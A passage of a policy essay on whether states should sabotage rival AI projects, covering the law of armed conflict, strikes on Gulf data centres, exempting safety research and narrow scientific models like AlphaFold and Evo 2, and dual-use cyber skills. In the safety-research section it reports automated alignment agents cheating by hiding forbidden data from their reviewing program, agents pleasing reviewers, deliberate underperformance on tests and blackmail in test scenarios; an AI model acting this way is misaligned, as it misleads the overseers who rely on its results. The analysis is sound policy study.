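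The report treats this as something to plan for, while acknowledging the danger. A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes's judgement that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the report's view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

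Stokes went further at an online event on 3 September, saying that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin to work out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. This would help them prepare to act but leave open the decision to do so. Neither the report nor his remarks are American government policy.

The proposed targets are data centres that "train and run" the system, so inference is not exempt. A site that served an AGI to ordinary customers would be a target. The report also weakens its own case for a strike by arguing that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, and that its arrival may be impossible to observe or to pin to one moment. A government could therefore bomb a data centre without knowing whether it was acting too early or too late, or whether the site ran only a chatbot.

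On 4 September, the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) replied that the report used a technology that doesn't exist yet to justify attacking Chinese civilian infrastructure, and that technological competition is no reason for war. It quoted an American critic, William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, who called it extremely reckless to strike data centres over how somebody might use them in the future. Guancha also acknowledged that a think tank's report is not a government decision. Its own article isn't an official Chinese position either.

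### Is a data centre a lawful target?

The law of armed conflict has no separate category for dual-use objects. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. Everything else is civilian, and nobody may attack it. China has joined the protocol. The United States has not ratified it but accepts much the same definition.

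A data centre that runs an army's command software can become a lawful target even if most of its customers are shops and hospitals. The attacker must still take precautions to limit civilian harm, and must call off the attack if it expects that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about how much indirect harm to count, such as deaths at a hospital that has lost its patients' records.

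"Purpose" in this definition means what the owner intends to do with an object, so it is not enough that someone could convert a chatbot company's chips. Both sweeping positions therefore look wrong. Guancha's description is right for a site with only civilian users, but it wouldn't protect one that also worked for the Chinese army. Remler points out that the state has the legal power to demand any company's help, but an attacker would need evidence that the state had used that power or meant to.

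These rules also cover only how states fight once a war has begun. A preventive strike would start one, and the UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Some governments claim a right to act first when an attack is imminent, but a training run would be hard to describe as an imminent attack. The Security Council rejected a similar argument when it condemned Israel's raid on Osirak.

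The law is less clear about the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. The experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, disagreed about whether data counts as an object. If it does not, a saboteur who corrupts a model without damaging hardware may not have attacked a civilian object, however much users relied on the model.

### Attacks in the Gulf

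Armed forces have already hit commercial data centres. In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. In April, analysts cited by The Washington Times (2026) said the United States had also attacked data centres in the region. An early strike hit one that processed banking transactions, which the newspaper's sources described as the main way of paying Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

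Nothing in these reports suggests that either side wanted to stop an AI project. The Revolutionary Guard reportedly also threatened that if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid, it would attack Stargate UAE, a site that the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI. Epoch projects that the site will have 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and two million in 2028. The threat did not depend on what anyone computed there, so the Guard could have made it even if OpenAI had obeyed every limit in MIRI's draft. A promise that covered only attacks meant to stop AI projects would not remove this danger.

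*When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) advises governments to disperse their data centres and protect them as critical infrastructure. Dispersal would limit the damage from any one missile, but it would also make the chips harder to count, which is why MIRI's draft would concentrate them.

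## Safety research: should it be protected, and can it be told apart from capability research?

A rival that sabotages an AI laboratory may also destroy the work meant to keep that laboratory's AI under control. Capability research makes AI better at tasks, while safety research tries to make it behave as people intend and to catch it when it doesn't. If a superintelligence that escaped control would endanger every country, a state that attacked another's safety research would raise its own risk. Covert sabotage might raise that risk by accident, since a training run that goes subtly wrong could produce an unreliable model instead of a useless one.

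States have helped rivals with safety before. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for nuclear locks with the Soviet Union, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). The locks prevented unauthorized detonations, and they were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

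AI safety differs from these locks in one important way. A state may hold back from building a superintelligence because it isn't sure it could control one. Better safety research could remove that doubt, and its rivals may fear a superintelligence under its control almost as much as one that escapes. Some invented numbers show the effect:

| | Builder goes ahead | Loses control if it does | Overall chance of lost control | Overall chance of dominance |
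|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safety research | 50% | 30% | 15% | 35% |
| With the safety research | 90% | 10% | 9% | 81% |

The research lowers the chance of a loss of control by 6 percentage points but raises the chance of dominance by 46. A rival would benefit only if it considered being dominated less than about 13% as bad as a loss of control. If the builder were certain to go ahead anyway, the research would help any rival that preferred being dominated to a loss of control. The case for protecting the research is therefore strong when a race is already under way, and weaker when fear of losing control is holding the builder back.

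### Training from human feedback

A state that wanted to spare safety research would still have to distinguish it from capability research. The best-known hard case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI on people's judgements of its behaviour.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an influential version of reinforcement learning from human preferences in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). In reinforcement learning, a program tries things and adjusts itself to earn more reward. But it's hard to write down a reward for a task like scrambling an egg, and a program may earn a badly written reward without doing what anyone wanted. Christiano and his colleagues linked this difficulty to worries that AI systems would pursue goals at odds with human values.

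Their solution was to learn the reward from people:

1. The program acts, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long.
2. The person picks the better clip.
3. A second program, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the clips people prefer.
4. The first program trains to earn a high score from the reward model, and the cycle repeats.

If the reward model gives two clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂). A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 points means 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's actual choices. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which has no obvious scoring formula.

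Five years later, OpenAI's alignment team applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that could continue a text but often failed to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked the model's own answers. The team trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. They called the result InstructGPT.

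The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT models also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks that called for answers based only on a supplied text. OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 set off a commercial race.

It is debatable whether this was a gain in capability. InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests until the team adjusted the training, so the method mostly made existing abilities easier to use. But a rival cares about what a model can do for its owner, and a model that follows instructions can do much more. The team had aligned the model with its users, some of whom have bad aims, so it could follow harmful instructions too. When asked to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic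 text than a GPT-3 of the same size.

The feedback training also took little compute. Ouyang and colleagues report 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest model, against 3,640 for GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so the feedback training took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave training unrestricted up to 10²² FLOPs, about twice that amount, so an inspector who counted only FLOPs would have had no reason to examine this run, even though it was one of the most commercially important of the decade.

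### Do safer models also tend to be more capable?

One example can't show how common such spillover is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) looked for a general pattern. Its co-author Dan Hendrycks later co-wrote the MAIM proposal. The paper combined 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. It then checked whether models that ranked high on this score also ranked high on safety tests. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety tests.

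| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS: recognizing what is morally relevant | 82% |
| TruthfulQA: avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench: giving answers people prefer | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs: avoiding stereotypes | 29% |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals) | −31% |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
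| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −81% to −88% |

In a study by Ren and colleagues, capability tests correlated with one another at 68% on average. The study concluded that around half of safety tests largely measure capability, which lets developers present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. Governments could be misled in the same way if they exempted research because of such scores.

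These figures compare finished models, but anyone deciding whether to exempt a research project needs to know what that project does. Bigger models do better on ETHICS, but that doesn't mean teaching a model ethics makes it better at mathematics. A low correlation doesn't prove that a project is harmless, either.

Newer measurements also give mixed results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another, and a widely reported test of bias seemed to measure reasoning instead. The exception was willingness to refuse harmful requests, which appeared to be a separate property. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

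AI agents, which act instead of just answering, complicate matters further. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that models with more knowledge tended to complete more tasks (a correlation of 0.60). They also tended to be somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, but this correlation weakened from −0.44 across 21 models to −0.16 across 40. In another comparison, a correlation of −0.64 among 7 models vanished when the sample grew to 18. States would be unwise to base a promise not to attack on figures that change this much with the choice of models.

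Some evidence suggests that developers can improve safety separately from capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard (2026)*, a review of research on agents, reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability much more than would be expected from general improvement. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents (2026)* notes early signs from several tests that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more. If so, progress in capability won't solve these problems on its own, and research on them is a better candidate for protection than research on giving people answers they like.

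### When AI does the safety research

Safety research becomes harder to tell apart from capability research once AI systems do the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that progress in alignment, the effort to make AI act as its developers or users intend, may depend on frontier models. Researchers need to study powerful systems because findings from weak ones may not carry over, and powerful systems can also do some of the research themselves. OpenAI planned in 2023 to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, though it disbanded the team responsible in 2024. Google DeepMind's safety plan also relies partly on AI to improve or replace human oversight.

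Researchers at Anthropic and its fellows programme have since built a working automated researcher for narrow problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, picked ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and giving in to jailbreaks. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and wrote the code. Each method was tested by using it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents used the scores to choose what to try next.

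The agents' leading methods reduced all ten behaviours, including on a test the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents beat the researchers' best idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from failed attempts while the researchers had one try, and because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

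Such work would barely register under a rule that counts training FLOPs. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, half an hour on one chip is about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The agents could try nearly 14,000 methods before the total reached 10²² FLOPs.

The system would also be easy to redirect, because it improves whatever its scoring program measures. In this study, the program measured safety and checked that general ability did not fall much. If someone replaced the safety tests with mathematics or programming tests, the same agents could look for ways to make models more capable. This wouldn't amount to an intelligence recursion, since methods that work on small models may not work on frontier models. But an outsider watching the chips could not tell which tests the agents were using.

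Plans to automate alignment fully come even closer to recursion. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which each AI agent helps to align the next, more capable one and to judge whether it is safe. Each step requires a stronger agent, so a state that promised to spare the whole chain would also be sparing a series of increasingly powerful models.

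Bowkis and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, also doubt that the chain would reliably produce safety. Capability research usually has clear measures of success, but much of alignment research depends on judgements that people often get wrong, such as whether a model that behaves well in a test will still do so once it has real power. Agents that learn to please human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes reviewers miss. Agents built from the same model may share blind spots. If five tests each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03% (0.2⁵) if the tests are independent, but 20% if they all share the same flaw.

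This weakens the argument that everyone gains from automated safety research. The agents might speed up capability work, where success is easier to measure, while producing safety results that merely look convincing. Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing failures that existing tests could measure. They still found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including attempts to hide forbidden data from the reviewing program, and excluded those runs.

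### A treaty that exempts protective work

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is a precedent for exempting research by its purpose. It bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so a state may grow a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine. The exemption makes sense because a ban on all such work would leave people defenceless against disease and against anyone who cheated. But the convention has no inspectors to check what the work is for.

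The Soviet Union abused this exemption almost immediately. In the early 1970s, around the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organization for medicines and vaccines, where tens of thousands of people worked on weapons. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989. Because nobody could check how the exemption was used, it hid Soviet cheating and also made it easy to suspect the Americans of cheating. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too.

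American biodefense work showed how ambiguous even defensive research can look. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed three secret projects. The CIA had built a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs and tested it without live pathogens. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same, and used it to make harmless bacteria. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a genetically modified Russian strain of anthrax to test an American vaccine.

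Officials considered all three projects defensive, and they probably were. Some arms control specialists thought the bomblet broke the treaty anyway, because the clause banning weapons and delivery devices has no exception for protective purposes. A foreign spy who found the bomblet would have struggled to tell why the CIA wanted it. AI safety researchers face a similar problem when they train a deceptive model to study deception, or test how well a model can hack.

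In biology, quantity helps somewhat in telling defensive work from offensive work. A vaccine laboratory needs far less anthrax than an arsenal does, so a vast production plant is suspicious whatever its stated purpose. Quantity helps less with AI, since the feedback training that made GPT-3 so much more useful took less than 2% of the computing power used to build it. Misjudging research could also do more immediate harm under MAIM, because suspicion could lead directly to sabotage, whereas suspicion about biological research fed a secret arms programme.

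### What rivals could work on together

A state willing to work on a topic with its rival presumably doesn't fear that topic much, so joint research is a good guide to what an exemption could cover. Bucknall and colleagues ask whether a shared project would advance AI everywhere, help the rival more than the state itself, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They apply these questions to four areas.

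Two areas of safety work look relatively easy. One is verification, such as ways to prove how much computing power a training run used. This work confirms facts about an AI system without improving it, though inspectors might learn secrets and a dishonest partner might plant a back door that let it fake compliance. The other is protocols, such as shared safety standards and definitions of an AI incident, which mostly record what both sides already know.

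Shared infrastructure and evaluation methods are harder cases. A computing cluster for safety experiments can also train dangerous models. An evaluation of hacking ability may reveal national weaknesses. Techniques that bring out a model's best performance in a test, such as asking it to "think step by step", can also improve its performance in ordinary use. Bucknall and colleagues still see room for cooperation in both areas, such as on tests of bias or software for running evaluations.

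The safety research that states could most easily share would help them check one another, but it wouldn't teach anyone how to control a superintelligence. The research most relevant to control is often the hardest to separate from capability research. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have worked with Chinese scientists more often than with those of any other foreign country. But most American safety research has no foreign co-author, and academic papers may reveal little about what companies do with their strongest models.

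### Which exemption would survive abuse?

Governments could define protected safety research in at least five ways. The table applies each definition to OpenAI's feedback training and Anthropic's automated researchers.

| Work is exempt if | Feedback training of GPT-3 | Automated alignment agents | Easiest abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its topic is safety | Exempt | Exempt | Relabel capability work |
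| Its training takes under 10²² FLOPs | Exempt | Exempt | Run many small experiments |
| Its authors publish everything | Exempt only if OpenAI released its data and code | Exempt only if the agents' failures and code are public too | Publish late, or leave out what matters |
| Rivals' scientists work on it | Exempt only with foreign staff | Exempt only with foreign staff | Use the results at a secret site |
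| It studies existing models without retraining them | Not exempt | Not exempt | Use the models to design better ones |

A rule that exempted safety research by topic would fail first, because developers could sincerely describe feedback training as alignment research, and a dishonest laboratory could describe almost anything that way. A FLOP limit is useful for keeping large training runs out of the exemption, but it can't separate safety research from capability research below that limit.

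Publishing safety research can ease rivals' fear that it will give its owner a lead, because everyone gets the results. Rivals can also check the work and use it to make their own AI safer. But publication may spread new capabilities, as happened with training on human feedback. Some safety findings are too dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way to make a model explain how to build a weapon. States could share those through a closed channel if they trusted one another not to use them.

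The rule against retraining is harder to abuse. It would protect research on how a model works internally, tests of its behaviour and tools for monitoring it. A laboratory couldn't use such a project as cover for building a stronger model on the same chips if inspectors could confirm that the model's parameters stayed the same. The rule would leave a lot of valuable research unprotected, including most attempts to train bad behaviour out of a model. It would also need a ban on using the model as an automated researcher, because an existing model can design its successor without being retrained.

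Joint staffing could cover some of the research that this rule leaves out. Scientists from both countries would see which tests the agents were trying to pass, which outsiders can't. They could also check the results with AI models from different laboratories, which may not share the same blind spots. But either side could take what it learned home and use it in secret, so the staff should not work on methods that would greatly strengthen a model.

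Safety research is also hard to spare in an attack because safety researchers usually share chips and buildings with everyone else at their company. A missile can't hit only the capability team, and even a cyberattack might disrupt the safety team's experiments. The joint cluster that Bucknall and colleagues discuss would put the research at a separate site, where an attack would endanger the attacker's own scientists and equipment. A promise to spare that site would be easier to believe than a promise to spare safety research in general. But the promise would protect only the work that companies were willing to move there, and they may not want to hand over their newest models, which safety researchers most need to study.

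## Scientific AI: could AlphaFold and its successors be exempt?

Unlike safety researchers, many scientists can do without the newest general models. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, only predicts the shapes of proteins. If any advanced AI could be safe from sabotage, it is probably a system like this.

### What makes a system narrow

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts the position of each atom from the order of the amino acids. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, calls this the realization of a half-century-old dream, because determining one shape in the laboratory could take months or years.

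*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the version that made the program famous. Its developers trained it mainly on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein shapes that scientists had found by experiment. The program also compares a protein with related proteins in other species, because amino acids that tend to change together probably touch in the folded protein. In a 2020 contest to predict unpublished structures, AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, while the runner-up scored about 75.

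AlphaFold is narrow partly because of its training data, which covers proteins but includes no text or software from which it could learn programming or persuasion. Its outputs are also limited to coordinates and a measure of confidence. It can't run an experiment, send a message or write code, so it couldn't design its own successor.

This gives AlphaFold a long breakout time in one sense, because its owner can't turn it into a general model with a little extra training and would have to start almost from nothing. However, the chips and engineers can move to a different project.

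### Where counting FLOPs goes wrong

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 64 of Google's own AI chips for about 11 days. Each chip can do 1.23 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so if they ran at 40% of that speed, training took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Training Grok 4 took about 170,000 times as much compute.

Newer biology models are much bigger. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, presents a model from the Arc Institute, a research nonprofit in California, and its partners. Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter of DNA, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word. It can estimate whether a mutation is harmful and write new DNA as long as a yeast chromosome.

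Evo 2 has 40.3 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion letters. The usual rule of thumb gives 6 × 40.3 × 10⁹ × 9.3 × 10¹² = 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Brixi and colleagues publish the same figure, but they probably used the same rule, so the match is weak confirmation. The hardware is a better check, since Marrogi and McCarty report in *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* that the training used 2,000 H100 chips. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, the training would take about 33 days, which is plausible.

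The rule of thumb is less accurate for ESM3, a protein model with 98 billion parameters. Its training data contained 771 billion tokens, so the rule gives an estimate of 4.5 × 10²³ FLOPs. The published figure is 1.07 × 10²⁴, probably because ESM3 went through its data more than twice. An inspector who knew only the size of the model and its dataset would have wrongly placed the run below the threshold for the ban in MIRI's draft treaty.

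| Model | Trained on | FLOPs | If someone trained it anew under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein structures | 3 × 10²¹ | Free |
| xTrimo | Protein sequences | 6 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| ESM3 | Protein sequences, structures and functions | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited without a carve-out |
| Evo 2 | DNA | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited without a carve-out |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Text and code | 3.28 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

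Evo 2, which writes DNA, and DeepSeek-V3, which writes software, are close together in this table, but a rival worried about superintelligence would have no reason to treat them alike. AlphaFold's place in the table is also a little uncertain. Marrogi and McCarty estimate that Evo 2 took about 150 times as much computing as AlphaFold, which would put AlphaFold at 1.5 × 10²² FLOPs and require two inspectors' signatures, but they don't specify which version of AlphaFold they mean.

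American policy once treated biological models more strictly than other AI. A 2023 executive order told developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOPs, but set the limit at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that xTrimo exceeded the lower limit by a factor of six. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The lower limit was a response to worries about engineered diseases, and it made some sense for that purpose.

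Few biology projects would come near these limits. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models and finds that progress depends more on data than on computing power. The largest biology training runs are about 100 times smaller than frontier runs. A separate, higher limit for biology would therefore allow the few projects that need it without letting anyone train a frontier-sized model. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOPs, for example, would be four times the compute used to train Evo 2 and one-fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

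But someone would have to check the training data. Brixi and colleagues fed DNA to Evo 2 as bytes, which computers also use to store English text, so the same code and chips could train on books or software. 10²⁵ FLOPs is about three times the compute needed to train DeepSeek-V3. The check would be easy for Evo 2 because its training data is public.

### Harmless to rivals, dangerous in the wrong hands

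A narrow system can still do a great deal of harm. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, a 2022 paper by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins, describes an experiment at the small American drug company where Urbina and Ekins worked. The company's software invented molecules and scored them, normally adding points for a useful effect on the body and subtracting points for predicted toxicity. For a conference on weapons, Urbina and Ekins made it reward toxicity instead and steered it towards compounds like the nerve agent VX.

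In less than six hours, the model proposed 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. They included VX and other known chemical weapons, none of which were in the training data. Some of the new molecules were predicted to be more toxic than any known agent.

These were predictions, and the company made none of the molecules. Some may be impossible to make, or less poisonous than predicted. A would-be poisoner would still need the ingredients, a laboratory and considerable skill. But switching the software from designing medicines to designing poisons took only a change to the scoring, so the breakout time for misuse was a few hours.

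Biological design tools have advanced since then. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a look back at the model's first year, describes the design of a complete 11-gene virus that infects bacteria. Such viruses could treat infections that antibiotics can't. To make it harder to design human viruses, Brixi and colleagues excluded all viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi from the training data. Evo 2 performed very badly on human viruses as a result, but the researchers warn that further training might undo this protection. Epoch AI found that only 1.4% of biology models, excluding frontier language models, had documented safeguards.

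This danger is serious, but it comes mostly from terrorists and criminals. It threatens the United States and China alike, so neither would gain much by bombing the other's drug companies. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise treat terrorism separately from deterrence. A government worried about a rival's biology models should ask the rival for better safeguards, and may well get them.

The two dangers can call for opposite policies. Anyone can download Evo 2, and Arc Institute counts over 100,000 downloads from one site alone. Open access reassures a rival state, which has the same model and so hasn't fallen behind, but it also makes it harder to keep the model from terrorists.

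Biology could still upset the balance of power if a state designed a disease and secretly vaccinated its own people against it. That would take much more than a good model, though, and a national vaccination campaign would be hard to hide.

### Narrow systems that would frighten a nuclear power

Narrow AI could also threaten a rival directly. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack, and several countries rely on submarines for this because submarines are hard to find. Hendrycks and colleagues' list of possible AI superweapons includes a "transparent ocean", in which AI reveals where the submarines are, and a system that locates mobile missile launchers on land.

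Suppose a country keeps four nuclear-armed submarines at sea and a rival has a 10% chance of tracking each one. If the chances are independent, the rival can track all four only 0.01% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 80%, that rises to 41%. A method that finds one submarine will tend to find the others, so the chances probably aren't independent, which makes 41% too low.

A submarine detector could be as narrow as AlphaFold. It would take in sonar recordings or satellite images and return a position on a map. It couldn't write software or improve itself, and it might need far less computing power than a chatbot. An exemption for every narrow system would therefore protect submarine detectors, one of the few AI projects that could make a nuclear-armed state fear for its survival within a single crisis.

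A project to detect submarines would be hard to identify from its AI alone, because marine biologists use similar methods to find whales. But no algorithm can find a submarine without data, so a state that wanted to track submarines across the ocean would probably need many microphones, drones or satellites. Rivals have a better chance of seeing those than of learning what a model does with the data.

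A narrow system could also speed up general AI, for instance by designing better chips. MIRI's draft treaty already restricts such research, and an exemption for science would have to exclude that research.

### When general models do narrow work

The argument so far has assumed that scientists use specialized tools, which is becoming less true. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that the company's general models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In one case, the model suggested how a small protein might attach to a target in the immune system, then wrote and ran a program to explore shapes that would fit.

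凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that 35 of GPT-6.2's 322 designs for small proteins (10.9%) attached to their targets in laboratory tests, with at least one success for each of the five targets. RFdiffusion, a specialized design program, had a 19% success rate in its original paper, though percentages from separate experiments aren't strictly comparable. Specialized models also helped GPT-6.2 by supplying the amino acid sequences and choosing which designs to test.

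A second experiment involved rewriting the parts of six small antibodies that bind their targets, and 128 of 182 new versions worked. On a computer test of protein design, OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. Nobody has yet checked those designs in a laboratory.

Specialized models still outperform general ones on some tasks. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) cites a study in which they predicted gene activity better than broader DNA models, though the gap may close with further training. But general models can operate the specialized ones or rebuild them. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools and running protein-design programs.

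The best reason for tolerating scientific AI such as AlphaFold is that its owner can't use it for AI research. That reason doesn't cover a general model, which a company can switch from proteins to AI research by typing a different request. Even a model that handles only proteins may be derived from a general one. For example, OpenAI built GPT-4b micro, the protein model in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, from a scaled-down version of one of its general models.

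The problem is even harder in mathematics because the field is so varied. GeekRadar reported in December 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shapes of spaces. That result seems unlikely to worry a rival's military. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a new quantum attack, found by a Claude model, on some of the mathematical problems behind codes designed to resist quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, judged that the attack doesn't break the American standards but expects it to improve. An exemption for mathematics would cover both results.

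### Three ways to write the exemption

States could define exempt science by its domain, by what a model can do, or by what its owner wants it for. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, takes the last approach. It counts all toxic chemicals as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception applies only if the types and quantities fit those purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

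Under the criterion, the convention would forbid making any of the 40,000 molecules as a weapon, even if no list mentions it. The criterion also lets industry use dangerous chemicals for peaceful purposes. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, but factories use large amounts of it to make plastics. Because quantities must fit the stated purpose, inspectors have something to measure. The treaty protects research into defences, much as the Biological Weapons Convention does, but it also has inspectors who can visit factories and ask questions.

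| Exempt if | AlphaFold | Evo 2 | General model used for biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| All its training data and outputs belong to an approved science | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tests show it can't do AI research, hack or find nuclear forces | Yes | Yes | No, if it is near the frontier |
| Its purpose is peaceful, and its type and size fit that purpose | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, until the owner changes its use |

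All three rules would spare AlphaFold and Evo 2. They differ over general models, and over how easily a state could cheat.

A rule based on domain is the easiest to check, since inspectors can read the training data and see what kind of output the model gives. The rule would have to cover the model's whole training history, or a company could take a general model, train it briefly on proteins and present the result as a biology model. It would also have to define the approved sciences quite specifically. "Protein structure" is probably safe, but "ocean science" might include the submarine detector and "mathematics" would include codebreaking.

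Capability tests come closest to measuring what rivals fear. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit training by capability, but thought capability too hard to predict. That objection is much weaker for narrow systems. A model trained only on protein structures won't turn out to be good at programming, and AlphaFold can't produce code at all.

Testing works less well on systems whose owners have something to hide. A developer can train a model to do badly on purpose. And a navy that wanted to prove its software couldn't find submarines would have to show a rival how well its sonar works, which it would never do. Vaynman and Volpe describe this trade-off between verification and secrecy.

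Purpose is the weakest of the three criteria for general models, because it can make misuse illegal without giving much warning of it. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, in 2013 and could lawfully keep chlorine for purposes such as treating water. In 2023, the treaty's investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe Syria's air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. The attack was illegal under the purpose criterion, but Syria's possession of chlorine had given little warning of it, and the warning could be even shorter with a general model.

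The part of the criterion about types and quantities is more useful. A laboratory that claimed to study proteins would have to explain why it trained on computer code, or why it used 10²⁶ FLOPs when the largest biology runs use about 10²⁴. With a list of approved sciences, inspectors could check the type of training data and the amount of compute without having to judge anyone's intentions. This rule would exempt AlphaFold and Evo 2 but not GPT-6.2, even when GPT-6.2 is designing a cancer drug. Scientists would lose some protection for their best new tool, and they will lose more if general models keep overtaking specialized ones.

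The value of an exemption also depends on where the work happens. Epoch AI finds that universities produce most published biology models, and a rival could leave a university's small cluster alone at little risk. Google would be harder to exempt because it uses the same kinds of chips to develop AlphaFold and Gemini.

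## Defensive cyber and military AI: when does protection look like a threat?

Armies and security teams would find it harder than biologists to do without the newest general models, because their opponents use those models too. Repairing software, guarding laboratories and shooting down incoming missiles all protect a state, but they also make it harder to hurt, and a rival whose safety depends on being able to hurt it may object.

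### One skill for repair and attack

Suppose a program reserves space for a 100-character name and never checks the length. Someone who sends 200 characters can overwrite whatever the computer stores next to the name, and may be able to make the machine run commands of their choosing. A programmer fixing this flaw and an attacker exploiting it both have to find the missing check and work out what input causes the problem. Their work differs only at the end, when the programmer adds a line of code and the attacker writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Even the repair can help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to see what changed and then attack anyone who hasn't updated.

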